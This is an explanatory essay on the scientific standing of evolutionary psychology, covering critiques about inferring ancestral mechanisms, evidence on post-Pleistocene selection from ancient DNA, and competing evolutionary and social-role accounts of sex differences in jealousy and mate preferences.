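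Researchers could classify behaviours by their effects, but different mechanisms can have the same effect. One person refuses old meat out of disgust and another because of the date on the packet. Researchers could instead classify behaviours by function, meaning the effect for which selection favoured them. But saying that a behaviour has a function in this sense assumes that selection produced it, which is what they set out to show. The remaining option is to classify behaviours by cause, so that two are of the same kind if the same psychological mechanism produced them. Smith thinks evolutionary psychologists need this kind of classification, but finds it circular too, because they identify the mechanisms by the behaviours that the mechanisms produce.

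The argument about causes is the weakest of the three, because behaviour is not the only evidence for a mechanism. Lieberman and colleagues identified their proposed kinship index partly by the cues that feed into it, which affected generosity and disgust at incest in the same way. This pattern supports a shared mechanism without assuming that the behaviours are of one kind, and a researcher who began by sorting behaviours would have had no reason to group kidney donation with incest. It does not show that an ancestor had the same mechanism, so Smith's three conditions remain unmet.

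Nettle and Scott-Phillips think Smith has mistaken the aim of the field. Evolutionary psychologists mainly want to know how mental mechanisms work now, and they use ideas about the past as a guide. On this view, critics who demand facts about extinct humans are pursuing a "red herring", because the method needs only uncontroversial assumptions, such as that there were two sexes and that some animals were dangerous. This is a good defence of the method as a way of discovering mechanisms, but Tooby and Cosmides also claim that the mechanisms exist because they helped our ancestors, and that claim does depend on facts about extinct humans. Maung answers that the uncontroversial facts are too general, since people could have hunted, gathered and cared for infants with many different kinds of mind.

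### How finely to divide a problem

Inferring a mechanism from a problem also requires deciding what counts as one problem. Escaping predators might be one problem or several, such as noticing an animal, judging whether it is hunting, and choosing between running and hiding, and each of these can be divided further. Escaping predators and finding a mate could also be grouped as parts of one larger problem, leaving descendants. If no principle determines how finely to divide problems, a theorist can predict one mechanism or fifty from the same facts about the past. Philosophers call this the grain problem. In Smith's view, it makes the matching problem worse, because researchers cannot match mechanisms they have no principled way to count.

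Biologists had already found it useful to divide the struggle to survive and reproduce into parts, each with its own theory, such as one about parents' investment in their young and another about favours between unrelated animals. Tooby and Cosmides assumed that the mind contains specialised mechanisms corresponding to these theories. Nettle and Scott-Phillips accept that this assumption is a gamble, because selection may not have divided up the mind as biologists divided up their subject. But researchers can revise the assumption if it stops producing new and successful predictions.

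The kinship index suggests that explanations of this kind can be tested. The index is a proposed single estimate of relatedness that guides both helping relatives and avoiding incest. The sibling data gave some support to this proposal over the alternative that people have two ways of recognising relatives, one for each purpose, that rely on different cues.

Another possible answer comes from the study of how bodies develop. In *Evo Devo meets the mind*, the philosopher Paul Griffiths argues that how an organism's development divides into parts helps determine which evolutionary problems are separate for it. If two traits grow from the same process, as with the chin and the rest of the jaw, selection may be unable to change one without changing the other. The right grain would then be a fact biologists could discover. To discover it for human motives, however, they would first have to know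 far more about how the brain develops.

### Blinking and language

In an essay for ProSocial World, Hagen accepts that a psychological adaptation must descend from an ancestral one, but argues that it is possible to show this. Smith herself considers it highly plausible that the eye-blink reflex evolved to protect the eye, and her first reason is that the reflex occurs in all groups of mammals and in birds. Traits that species share because they inherited them from a common ancestor are called homologies. If all mammals blink, the ancestors of humans almost certainly blinked too. Smith accepted this without a fossil or a known gene for blinking, so comparing species can sometimes solve the matching problem. Hagen lists research that compares humans with other animals in spatial memory, maternal care and avoidance of disease.

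This refutes the claim that evolutionary psychology is impossible in principle, but how much of the field it defends depends on how much people share with other animals. Humans and chimpanzees last had a common ancestor about six million years ago, and Maung notes that social behaviour differs even between communities of the same primate species. Some human conditions also combine features found in other animals with features that may be unique to humans. Depression can involve inflammation, which many animals have, but explaining how inflammation evolved would not explain a depressed person's guilt or shame.

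Hagen concedes that traits found only in humans are harder to test. No other primate has language, so comparing species cannot show that our ancestors had it or what it was for. Some researchers think that selection favoured language itself. Others think it is a by-product of a more general ability, such as placing one structure inside another, or that it arose from learning and people's need to coordinate. Genetics may eventually help. Rare mutations in the FOXP2 gene disrupt language, and stretches of DNA that regulate the gene changed unusually fast in the human lineage. But FOXP2 has other effects, and selection may have acted on those, so Hagen calls the evidence suggestive at best.

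To show that biologists can study unique traits even without genetic evidence, Hagen imagines an animal with a complicated soft organ that no other species has. The organ leaves no fossils and nobody knows its genes. It might be an adaptation, or pollution might have caused it. Hagen is right that biologists could still learn a good deal by studying how the organ develops, what it does and how the animal lives. But they could also test whether pollution causes it by raising some of the animals in clean water, whereas nobody can raise children without a culture to see which motives they develop. Researchers studying unique human traits therefore have to rely much more on whether the trait looks well designed for its supposed task, which raises Gould and Lewontin's worry again.

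Hagen also argues, more generally, that scientists infer the best available explanation and do not need direct evidence for everything it implies. The biologist Jerry Coyne makes the same argument in *Did a philosopher make evolutionary psychology impossible?* (2020). He says that under Smith's standard, biologists could not trust any family tree of species without a complete fossil record. Coyne would look for similar behaviour in other primates, or check whether less promiscuous men have fewer children, and adjust confidence in a hypothesis according to the results. He also agrees with the critics that much evolutionary psychology is untestable storytelling.

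Smith denies holding psychology to a special standard and says that biologists routinely use methods that evolutionary psychologists cannot. Maung adds that counting children today reveals little about who had more children in prehistory, because the same trait may have had different effects then. Both sides can be right, since an inference may be legitimate but weak.

### How much a successful prediction counts

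Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much more a surprising prediction counts than an unsurprising one. Let S be the hypothesis that selection produced some preference, and C the hypothesis that people learn it from their culture. Suppose that one of them is true and that they start out equally probable, at 0.5 each. Write P(E | S) for the probability of a finding E if S is true, and P(E | C) for its probability if C is true. After researchers observe E, the probability of S is

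P(S | E) = 0.5 × P(E | S) / (0.5 × P(E | S) + 0.5 × P(E | C))

Suppose the preference is found in most cultures. This finding might have a probability of 0.9 if S is true, but it might still have a probability of 0.8 if C is true, because cultures have much in common and copy each other. The finding raises the probability of S only from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 0.53. Now suppose S leads to a new and surprising prediction that has a probability of 0.9 if S is true but only 0.2 if C is true. If the prediction comes true, the probability of S rises from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or 0.82.

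The table adds what happens when the predicted result does not appear, and a case in which both hypotheses predict the finding equally well.

| Finding | Probability if S is true | Probability if C is true | S after the finding appears | S after it fails to appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference exists in most cultures | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| New, surprising prediction | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
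| Something both predict equally | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

It would take thirteen independent findings like the first to support S as strongly as one like the second. Surveys of the same preference in additional countries are not independent, because whatever makes some cultures alike may make others alike too. The surprising prediction is also a riskier test of S, because if it failed, the probability of S would fall to 0.11.

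These numbers are invented, and in practice the hardest one to estimate is the probability of the finding if selection was not responsible. Researchers can judge it only for the rival explanations they have thought of. The bluebirds' behaviour is what one would expect if the birds had recognised the dummy, but Barash presumably thought it would be surprising under any explanation but his own.

### What the criticism defeats

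The matching problem is most damaging for explanations of depression. Maung describes three kinds of evolutionary explanation. In the first, a mechanism for regulating sadness has broken down. In the second, low mood once helped people avoid fights with dominant rivals or wait out temporary setbacks, but no longer helps in modern life. In the third, depression is still useful because it keeps people's attention on a difficult problem. Depression may also be a by-product with no use at all. To choose between these explanations, researchers would need to know what the ancestral mechanism did and whether it helped, which they cannot learn by describing today's symptoms more carefully. This is the third row of the table, in which evidence does not change the probabilities. Unless someone derives different predictions about living people from these explanations, Smith's criticism means that we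 cannot claim to know that any of them is true, although one may be.

The criticism also defeats explanations supported only by their fit with a known trait, such as the proposal that yawning spreads to keep groups vigilant. A hypothesis supported mainly by a preference found in many cultures does only slightly better, at 0.53 compared with 0.5. When a theorist predicts a specific number of modules from a list of ancestral problems, the grain problem makes that number arbitrary until experiments show which abilities share a mechanism.

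Smith's argument does not defeat claims about mechanisms that people have now. Researchers tested whether women's preferences shift and whether men prefer a particular waist-to-hip ratio, and those tests required no knowledge of the Pleistocene. Her argument also does not defeat claims about the past when related species share the trait, as with blinking. In a passage that Coyne quotes, Smith writes that nobody should dispute that the human mind is a product of evolution.

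The kinship index falls between these cases. The sibling data confirmed a surprising prediction, like the one in the second row of the table, so they strongly support the proposed mechanism and give some support to the view that selection built it. But selection might have favoured the mechanism because it prevented incest, directed help to relatives, or did both. If each of these histories would have produced the same mechanism, experiments on how it works today cannot show which one occurred.

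## How much is known about the environments that shaped human motives?

To predict a mechanism from an ancestral problem, evolutionary psychologists need good reason to think that ancestors faced it. Some claims about the past are nearly certain, such as that women became pregnant and that snakes bit people. Others are guesses about how people lived hundreds of thousands of years ago. Many hypotheses depend on both kinds of claim.

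### Defining the ancestral environment

The psychiatrist John Bowlby introduced the term "environment of evolutionary adaptedness" in 1969 to explain why small children everywhere cling to their mothers. He argued that clinging was not a disorder, because staying close had kept infants alive in the conditions where the behaviour evolved. Tooby and Cosmides adopted the term and, in their early papers, tied it to the Pleistocene, the epoch of ice ages that ended about 11,700 years ago. Many readers took the term to mean hunter-gatherer life on the African savannah. Tooby and Cosmides told Laland and Brown, for their book *Sense and Nonsense* (2002), that they had never held this view and had simplified for readers who assumed that all behaviour must be useful today.

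In their later definition, the ancestral environment of an adaptation is a "statistical composite" of the past conditions that mattered to it. Each condition counts in proportion to how often ancestors met it and how much it affected their fitness. Suppose that one ancestor in ten lived where venomous snakes were common, and that a quick fear of snakes was worth 20 units of fitness there. The other nine lived where snakes were rare, and needless alarms cost them 1 unit each. The average effect of the fear is

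0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1

The fear therefore spreads, although most ancestors would have been better off without it. A researcher who imagined a typical ancestor's life would have predicted that the fear would not spread.

Laland and Brown doubt that anyone could work out such a composite of past environments for a real motive. Researchers would have to find out when the underlying mechanism first appeared, perhaps in an ancestor that was not yet human, and then weight every environment since. Tooby replied that the starting date matters little, because selection went on modifying the mechanism into the Pleistocene. As Laland and Brown point out, this assumes that earlier conditions had no lasting effect on the mind and that selection has changed the mind little since the Pleistocene.

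Nettle and Scott-Phillips think that evolutionary psychologists can manage with a few uncontroversial facts about the past. But *The role of 'the environment' in cognitive and evolutionary psychology* argues that researchers seem to need detailed information about the ancestral environment even to specify what a mechanism is for. Each position is reasonable for some hypotheses. To explain a fear of heights, researchers need to know only about gravity, but to explain a preference for partners who share food, they need to know a good deal of social history.

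The anthropologist William Irons proposed a different concept in 1998, the "adaptively relevant environment". It consists of the particular features of the surroundings that a mechanism needs to raise fitness. For the kinship index, these would include mothers who care for newborns in front of their older children, and siblings who grow up together. Both are common in modern cities, so the mechanism should still work there. It should go wrong wherever unrelated children grow up together, in any century. With this concept, researchers can check whether a society has the relevant features without first deciding whether modern life as a whole is unnatural.

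### Which premises are secure?

The most secure premises about ancestral environments come from physics and physiology. Falls injured people, spoiled meat made them ill, pregnancy lasted about nine months, and women then nursed infants who could not feed themselves. Laland and Brown also accept that salt and sugar were not abundant, as a reasonable guess.

Social life is much harder to reconstruct, because it leaves few physical traces. An AI developer who kept the training logs could look up the equivalent facts, but researchers who study human evolution have to infer them from three indirect sources.

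Living foragers show how people can live without farms, but they differ greatly from one another, and many trade with farmers. Other primates are also an uncertain guide, because their mating habits differ. Chimpanzees of both sexes mate with many partners, gorilla groups often contain one breeding male and several females, and gibbons mostly live in pairs. Fossils help a little. In primates whose males compete for several females, males tend to be much larger than females. Men are only somewhat larger than women, which suggests that some ancestral men had several partners but most did not.

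Archaeologists can often tell what people ate, but seldom who shared it with whom. According to Laland and Brown, archaeologists dispute whether *Homo erectus*, and even the Neanderthals, hunted large animals, shared food, had home bases or spoke much. Many think these habits emerged as late as 40,000 years ago. Calling our ancestors hunter-gatherers does not settle these questions, because the description is so broad that it also fits wasps and rats.

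Some premises are partly certain and partly guesswork. Fertilisation takes place inside a woman's body, so no ancestral man could be sure that a child was his. But the strength of selection depended on how often men unknowingly raised other men's children, which physiology does not show. A precaution that was worth the effort if one child in five had a different father might not have been worth it if the figure was one in a hundred.

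The table ranks some premises from the most to the least secure. The order of the last four is a matter of judgement.

| Premise about the past | Main evidence | A hypothesis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Falls injured people | Physics, anatomy | People overestimate drops when looking down |
| Women bore the costs of pregnancy and nursing | Physiology | Women doubt men's commitment |
| Young siblings usually lived with their mother | Infants' dependence, foragers, other apes | Childhood cues feed a kinship index |
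| Sugar was scarce | Wild foods, foragers' diets | People like sweetness |
| People lived in small groups and dealt with the same partners repeatedly | Foragers, other primates | People watch for those who take favours and return none |
| Fathers' food and protection kept children alive | Foragers, disputed archaeology | Women prefer men with resources |
| Men fairly often raised other men's children unknowingly | Rates in recent populations | Men guard against sexual infidelity |
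| A missed chance to mate cost a man more than a futile approach | Reasoning about reproduction, no measurements | Men overestimate women's interest |

A hypothesis can look more secure than it is because one of its premises is certain. The explanation of women's scepticism about men's commitment starts from the fact that women, not men, become pregnant. But it also requires that men left often enough, and that their help mattered enough, for suspicion to benefit women on balance. If grandmothers and aunts could feed a child nearly as well, a father's absence would have done less harm.

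### Problems that changed as minds changed

Tooby and Cosmides's composite allows for variety, but selection can build a complex mechanism only if some part of the problem lasts. Stone Age people lived in deserts and forests, beside oceans and in the Arctic. The climate was also unstable, and fossils show that brain size increased strikingly in the periods when the climate fluctuated most. In a thesis at Central European University, Ben Schermbrucker argues that erratic climates could still have put steady pressure on social life. A band might face drought in one century and cold in another, and need reliable allies in both.

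Buller objects that social problems did not stay the same long enough for evolution to produce a specialised mechanism for each. Much of what mattered to an ancestor was the behaviour of other people, whose minds were evolving too. If people became better at spotting lies, for example, successful liars would be those who lied in new ways, and spotting lies would become a different problem.

Machery and Barrett respond to this objection by discussing predators and prey. Foxes and hares each keep changing the problem the other faces, yet both have bodies well suited to the chase, because speed helps in every generation.

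The reply shows that adaptation to a changing problem is possible as long as some part of the problem persists. It is less useful for predicting the details. Detecting lies was presumably always worthwhile, so it is reasonable to expect people to have some ability to do it. Predicting which cues they rely on is much riskier, because liars could have evolved to suppress a cue that once gave them away. The cues in the kinship index are less vulnerable to this, since a mother caring for a newborn is hard to fake.

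People also changed their surroundings in ways that altered selection. Laland and Brown (2006) describe evolution as a cycle in which organisms modify their environment, which then selects among them. Dairy farming is the standard human example. Most mammals lose the ability to digest milk sugar after infancy, but mutations that preserve it spread among peoples who kept dairy animals. The anthropologist John Hawks notes in *How human evolution has been speeding up* that no such selection occurred where dairy animals were unimportant. These mutations spread after the Pleistocene, by which time, according to many evolutionary psychologists, the mind had already taken its present form.

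### Has the mind changed since the Pleistocene?

Tooby and Cosmides wrote that "our modern skulls house a Stone Age mind". As Buller explains, they reason that people have farmed for only about 10,000 years, or roughly 400 generations, which is too short for selection to build a complex mechanism. In a 1987 paper, Cosmides and Tooby allowed for "minor modifications" since the Pleistocene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to evolutionary psychologists the stronger view that mental mechanisms are no longer under selection at all.

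Laland and Brown already had reason to doubt the stronger view in 2002. They cite a review of 63 studies of 62 species, in which selection of median strength would shift a trait by one standard deviation in just 25 generations. But selection measured over a few years may not continue at that rate for millennia, and other species provide only indirect evidence about human history.

Ancient DNA offers a more direct test. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. A genetic variant can become more common in a region because its carriers have more children or because carriers migrate there. To separate these causes, the researchers tested whether the date at which people lived helped predict how common each variant was,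 after accounting for how closely the people in the sample were related. They treated a steady trend that ancestry could not explain as evidence of selection.

One study found 479 regions of the genome where selection was more than 99% probable. The largest previous count from a single study of this kind was 21. One variant that greatly raises the risk of coeliac disease rose from almost none to about 20% of copies of the gene in 4,000 years. Another, which makes tuberculosis more likely, spread for some 6,000 years and then became rarer, perhaps because the diseases people encountered changed.

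Most of the clear cases of selection seem to concern the body. Akbari and colleagues tested whether the selected variants accounted for more of the inherited variation in a trait than comparable variants did. They accounted for 5.7 times as much for blood and immune traits, 1.2 times as much for behavioural traits, and 1.0 times as much for psychiatric and neurological traits. The last two figures did not differ significantly from 1, the value expected if selection were not concentrated on those traits.

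The researchers also looked for selection spread thinly over many variants, using polygenic scores, which add up hundreds or thousands of small genetic associations to predict a trait. Of 563 scores, 44 showed a significant trend on all three tests. Over 10,000 years, the average score for schizophrenia fell by 0.74 standard deviations, while the scores for intelligence tests and years of schooling rose by 0.74 and 0.63. To reconcile this with the earlier result, Akbari and colleagues suggest that so many variants affect the brain that selection on most of them is too weak to detect individually.

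Migration can produce false trends in such scores, so the researchers repeated the schooling analysis with associations measured in East Asians, whose population history is different, and the trend remained. It was much weaker, but in the same direction, when they used comparisons within families. Other geneticists are divided about the results. Iain Mathieson, who led an earlier study of ancient DNA, told Carl Zimmer (2026) of *The New York Times* that he was "less convinced" by the polygenic findings than by the 479 regions. Sasha Gusev said the study's findings "still require a leap of faith".

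Even if the trends are real, they do not show which traits selection favoured. Variants associated with smoking became rarer for 10,000 years, but Europeans have smoked tobacco for only about 460 years. Nobody went to school for most of the period either, and the variants associated with more schooling overlap heavily with those associated with a lower risk of diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* variants that now predict schooling, but nobody knows what the selection was *for*.

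Some writers have ignored this distinction. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026), an essay on Anthropology.net, says Emil Kirkegaard cited an early version of the study as evidence that hunter-gatherers were "much duller than the farmers". Polygenic scores are a poor basis for such comparisons. Hawks explains that the associations behind the scores depend on which variants tend to occur together in the population studied, and these patterns differ between populations, including past ones.

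The study is strong evidence that selection on humans continued after the Pleistocene, but it does not show that a new mental mechanism arose afterwards. About two-thirds of the favoured variants had existed long before the selection that Akbari and colleagues detected, and making old variants more or less common is more likely to adjust a mechanism than to create one. Such adjustments could still affect motives, for example by making people more or less fearful or by changing how strong a cue has to be before they respond. Error management theory makes predictions about such thresholds. It is therefore safer to assume that people 12,000 years ago felt fear and jealousy than that they felt them as readily as people do now.

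### The weakest premise

Suppose a hypothesis needs three premises about the past, with probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.5. If the premises are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 0.47. Even if they are not, it cannot be higher than 0.5, so better evidence about the first two would hardly change it. An argument from the past can therefore make a prediction no more certain than the argument's least certain premise. The prediction may still come true for some other reason, and experiments on living people can support it directly.

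## Do jealousy and mate preferences come from evolution or from social roles?

An evolutionary explanation is easier to judge when there is a rival explanation for the same behaviour. Jealousy and mate choice are the best-studied case. Evolutionary psychologists attribute certain differences between men and women to the problems that ancestral men and women faced, while social-role theorists attribute them to the positions that men and women hold in society. Both sides accept much of what people report in surveys, so they have to look for cases where their explanations predict different things. Penke and Asendorpf (2007) call sex differences in jealousy a "prominent testing ground" for the evolutionary approach.

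### The evolutionary derivation

The evolutionary argument rests on parental investment theory, which the biologist Robert Trivers published in 1972. Parental investment is anything a parent does for one child that improves that child's chance of surviving but leaves the parent less able to invest in other children. Pregnancy and nursing can take a woman years, while a man can father a child in minutes. Trivers reasoned that the sex that invests more will be choosier, because it loses more from a bad choice, and that members of the other sex will compete to mate with it.

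Many human fathers also invest a good deal in their children. If their food and protection helped children survive, women gained by choosing men who were able and willing to provide. The number of children a man had depended more on his partners' fertility, which declines with age, so men gained by preferring signs of youth and health. Buss argues in *Psychological sex differences* that men and women differ psychologically in the areas where they faced different problems.

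In *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, Buss, Larsen and colleagues (1992) applied this reasoning to infidelity. A man whose partner slept with someone else might lose a chance to have a child and then spend years raising another man's child. A woman always knew that her child was her own, but she could lose her partner's help to another woman. Buss and colleagues suggested that a man's deep emotional attachment to someone else was a reliable early sign of this loss. They expected both kinds of infidelity to distress both sexes, but predicted that sexual infidelity would distress men more than women, and that emotional infidelity would distress women more than men.

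A small calculation brings out a further prediction. Suppose that a man who unknowingly raises another man's child loses m because he has missed a chance to have his own, and k because he has spent his care on the wrong child. If jealous vigilance lowers the probability of this by q and costs g in time and quarrels, it benefits him when

q × (m + k) > g

A woman whose partner leaves loses some share s of his care, so vigilance benefits her when

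q × s × k > g

Because k appears in both formulas, men and women both have more reason to be jealous where fathers do more for their children. Suppose q is 0.1, m is 2 and g is 0.5. If fathers give care worth 1 unit, a man's vigilance saves 0.3, which is less than g, so it isn't worthwhile. If they give 8 units, it saves 1, which is more than g, so it is worthwhile. Buss and colleagues stated this prediction in words in 1992, long before anyone tested it across a range of societies.

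### The social-role derivation

The psychologists Wood and Eagly (2012), in *Biosocial Construction of Sex Differences and Similarities in Behavior*, start from the division of labour. Men are on average larger and stronger, and women bear and nurse children. How much these facts matter depends on the economy. A woman with an infant cannot easily hunt far from camp, but she may be able to garden, and upper-body strength is of little use in an office. People see what work men and women do and conclude that each sex has the personality traits suited to its work. They raise children to have those traits, and adults expect them of one another and of themselves.

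Social-role theory therefore includes biology but does not require separate mental mechanisms for men and women. Wood and Eagly complain that the evolutionary theories reduce culture to "triggers to activate particular preformed responses".

The theory can explain mate preferences by assuming only that people see what is in their interest. Where men earn most of the money and women run the home, a woman can get an income by marrying a good earner, and a man can get a well-kept home by marrying a good housekeeper. If men's earnings rise with age, the woman also has a reason to marry someone older.

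Both theories imply that women in most countries today will care more than men about a partner's income. But if women want good earners because they depend on men's wages, the sex difference should shrink as women earn more. If selection produced the preference, some difference should remain, although the evolutionary theory doesn't predict how large.

Social-role theory deals less with infidelity than with mate preferences. The main rival to the evolutionary explanation of jealousy comes from psychologists who study how people reason about relationships. Like social-role theory, it relies on what men and women learn from living in a society.

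### Which infidelity is worse?

Buss and colleagues asked 202 students to imagine that a partner had become interested in someone else. The students had to choose whether they would be more upset if the partner had passionate sex with that person or formed a deep emotional attachment to them. Sex was more upsetting for 60% of the men and 17% of the women. In another sample of 309 students, the figures were 49% and 19%.

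In the second sample, 55% of men who had been in a committed sexual relationship found the sexual infidelity worse, compared with 29% of men who had not. This difference among men was nearly as large as the difference between the sexes. Experience made no significant difference among women. Buss and colleagues suggested that a man's jealousy mechanism becomes active once he has been in such a relationship, but he might also learn from the experience.

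They also had 55 students imagine each kind of infidelity while instruments recorded their sweating, pulse and frowning. Men sweated more at the thought of sexual infidelity, and women at the thought of emotional infidelity. Men's pulse rose by 4.8 beats a minute for the sexual scene and 3.0 for the emotional one, while women's rose about equally for both. The frowning results were not statistically significant. DeSteno, Bartlett and colleagues (2002), in a paper also called *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, object that sexual images of any kind arouse men. Without a clear result for frowning, the measurements don't show whether the men were distressed.

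The questionnaire results favour the evolutionary hypothesis, because the researchers had predicted the pattern and found a large difference. But the pattern could also have arisen in another way.

### Two betrayals for the price of one

DeSteno and Salovey (1996), in *Evolutionary Origins of Sex Differences in Jealousy*, proposed the double-shot hypothesis. Many people think that one kind of infidelity, sexual or emotional, implies the other. A woman who believes that men often have sex without love, but seldom fall in love without wanting sex, will take her partner's emotional attachment to someone else as a sign of both. She will then find it worse than sexual infidelity, even if men and women dislike each betrayal equally.

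To test this, DeSteno and Salovey gave 114 students the question from 1992 and asked them how likely each kind of infidelity was to lead to the other. They subtracted one nine-point rating from the other, so a positive score meant that a student thought love was more likely to lead to sex than sex was to lead to love. Women scored 2.62 on average and men 0.25. These beliefs predicted people's choices, and after controlling for them, DeSteno and Salovey found that being a man or a woman had no statistically significant additional effect. They found the same in 141 adults with an average age of 45, and concluded that beliefs explain the sex difference.

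Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Among the students, women's odds of choosing emotional infidelity (the number who chose it divided by the number who did not) were 3.2 times men's, and still about 2.1 times men's after the adjustment for beliefs. Among the adults, the adjustment reduced the ratio from 2.2 to 1.4. The samples were too small to show that the remaining difference is zero. Researchers later measured such beliefs in 477 people, along with attitudes to trust, gender roles and casual sex, and found that none of these accounted for the sex difference.

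Evolutionary psychologists rewrote the question to rule out the second betrayal. In one version, the partner either has sex with no chance of emotional involvement or becomes attached with no chance of sex. Men and women still answered differently. Buss and others also suggested that selection might have shaped the beliefs themselves. DeSteno and colleagues replied that the argument becomes circular if evolutionary psychologists can absorb every proposed alternative in this way.

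### Remembering seven digits

DeSteno and colleagues therefore began by asking 111 students to rate their reactions to each kind of infidelity separately as well as to choose between them. The usual sex difference appeared only in the forced choice. On the rating scales, both sexes rated sexual infidelity as more upsetting, with an average of 6.42 out of 7 against 6.01 for emotional infidelity.

They then reasoned that an evolved jealousy mechanism should work automatically, so it should still work when people have little attention to spare. They had 121 students make the forced choice, about half of them while trying to remember a string of seven digits. The table gives the percentage of participants who found sexual infidelity worse in these experiments and the earlier ones.

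| Sample | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Buss and colleagues, 202 students | 60% | 17% |
| Buss and colleagues, 309 students | 49% | 19% |
| DeSteno and Salovey, 114 students | 51% | 25% |
| DeSteno and Salovey, 141 adults | 58% | 38% |
| DeSteno and colleagues, 111 students | 54% | 34% |
| DeSteno and colleagues, 64 students with no digits to remember | 96% | 36% |
| DeSteno and colleagues, 57 students remembering digits | 92% | 65% |

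Most women who were trying to remember digits chose sexual infidelity as more upsetting. DeSteno and colleagues concluded that the sex difference disappears when people cannot deliberate, and that women choose emotional infidelity only after working out what it implies. The result supports the double-shot account, but less strongly than they suggest. The difference between men and women fell from 60 percentage points to 28, and 28 points is more than chance would usually produce in groups of this size. Almost every man chose sexual infidelity whether or not he was remembering digits, so the experiment could not have detected an increase among men.

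The experiment also tests only one idea of an evolved mechanism, that it works automatically. A mechanism that weighs what a partner's behaviour implies might well need attention. DeSteno and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that such reasoning is a general ability and not a jealousy module. They may be right, but then the experiment is evidence against an automatic module specific to each sex, and weaker evidence about whether selection shaped what makes men and women jealous.

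### Murders and real affairs

Harris (2003), in *A Review of Sex Differences in Sexual Jealousy*, reviewed the other evidence for the evolutionary hypothesis and found support only in forced choices between imagined infidelities, not in reports of real ones. Buss and colleagues had also cited evidence that male sexual jealousy is the leading cause of wife-beating and of the killing of spouses in many cultures. Harris pointed out that men commit more murders of every kind. If men commit 900 murders and women 100, and jealousy motivates a tenth of each, jealous men will kill 90 people and jealous women 10, even though jealousy is an equally common motive in both sexes. After adjusting for men's higher overall murder rate, Harris found no significant sex difference in how often jealousy was the motive.

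Brad Sagarin and colleagues answered part of this criticism in 2012 by combining about 200 results from 47 independent samples. They tested whether the gap between reactions to sexual and emotional infidelity was different for men and women. According to the psychologist Robert Kurzban's blog post *Sex Differences in Jealousy* (2012), they found a clear difference on rating scales, so forced-choice questions cannot be its only cause. In the seven samples of people who had experienced a real infidelity, the difference was 0.234 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.020 to 0.448).

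This slightly favours the evolutionary prediction over the claim that the difference comes from how the question is asked. If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.234 means that a randomly chosen man would lean further towards sexual jealousy than a randomly chosen woman about 57% of the time. The lower end of the interval is also close to zero. A team of researchers who disagreed about the theory later ran identical studies in several settings and found the difference with both ratings and forced choices.

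Other factors can matter more than a person's sex. In *Relationship status and gender-related differences in response to infidelity*, a study of 1,572 people, relationship status was associated with a 1.01-point difference in ratings of sexual infidelity, and sex with a difference of only 0.12 points. De Visser, Richters and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of 8,386 Australians for *Romantic jealousy* and found partial support for both the evolutionary and the social-cognitive explanations.

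Related predictions have had mixed results. Evolutionary psychologists expected a rival's good looks to provoke more jealousy in women, and a rival's dominance more in men. *Jealousy as a Function of Rival Characteristics* (Pollet and Saxton, 2020) combined data from several thousand people and found a small sex difference for looks and none for dominance. In 1992, Buss and colleagues also predicted that men's sexual jealousy would diminish as their partners grew older and less fertile. An early study found that the sex difference continued into later life. *Sex Differences in Distress From Infidelity in Early Adulthood* reports four attempts to repeat that study, with a total of 1,952 people. When combined with the original data, they showed a reduced sex difference in younger people and none in older ones. The failed replication fits the 1992 prediction better than the original result did,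 although older couples differ from students in many ways besides fertility.

### Equal countries and same-sex couples

If sex differences in jealousy came from unequal roles, they should be small in Norway, one of the most gender-equal countries in the world. Kennair, Bendixen and Schmitt (2025), in *Male Sex, Masculinization, Sexual Orientation, and Gynephilia Synergistically Predict Increased Sexual Jealousy*, gave Norwegians four versions of the forced choice. On average, heterosexual men found the sexual side of infidelity worse in 58.5% of the dilemmas and heterosexual women in 30.7%. This 28-point difference is close to the 30 points Buss and colleagues found in their larger American sample. The similarity is only weak evidence against a simple social-role explanation, because the comparison covers two countries and the studies recruited their volunteers differently.

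Kennair and colleagues found a figure of about 30% for gay men, close to that for heterosexual women. *A Reproductive Threat-Based Model of Evolved Sex Differences in Jealousy* (2012) also describes the sex difference as absent among gay men and lesbians. The difference also disappears when heterosexual people imagine a partner being unfaithful with someone of the partner's own sex. Such an affair cannot produce a child, so men's jealousy seems to respond to the risk that another man will get their partner pregnant.

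Before evolutionary psychologists reached this explanation, one of them, Donald Symons, suggested that gay men's desire for variety suppressed their jealousy. Gay couples may also have different expectations about sex outside the relationship. Only the reproductive-threat account implies that a bisexual man's jealousy should depend on whether his partner can become pregnant. Kennair and colleagues cite a survey in which bisexual men answered like heterosexual men when asked about a female partner. That favours the reproductive-threat account, but bisexual men with girlfriends may also adopt the expectations of the heterosexual couples around them.

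### Fathers' care in eleven populations

Nearly all this evidence comes from industrial societies. A team of anthropologists has since put the questions to 1,048 people in 11 populations, eight of them small-scale societies such as the Hadza foragers of Tanzania and the Tsimane of Bolivia. People made the forced choice and also rated infidelities on a five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good". The anthropologists, who had worked in these places for years, separately assessed how much time fathers spent with their children and how much they provided for them.

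In nine of the 11 populations, more men than women found sexual infidelity worse. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, slightly more women than men did, and among the Tsimane every respondent did. After the researchers allowed for differences between the samples, the sex difference varied little across populations. That result favours the evolutionary hypothesis, because men's and women's work differs greatly from one population to another.

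But people's population predicted how harshly they judged infidelity much better than their sex did. Most women found emotional infidelity worse than sexual infidelity in only four populations, including Los Angeles and Okinawa. Under the 1992 hypothesis, a man's emotional attachment to another woman was the best warning that he would stop providing. But several Tsimane women explained that a man who has sex with another woman stops caring for his children, who then fall ill, and that this would not happen if he were only emotionally attached. Himba women in Namibia also thought that sex was more likely than love to lead a man to give his resources to someone else. Women seem to worry about losing a man's help, as parental investment theory implies, but to learn locally which behaviour threatens it.

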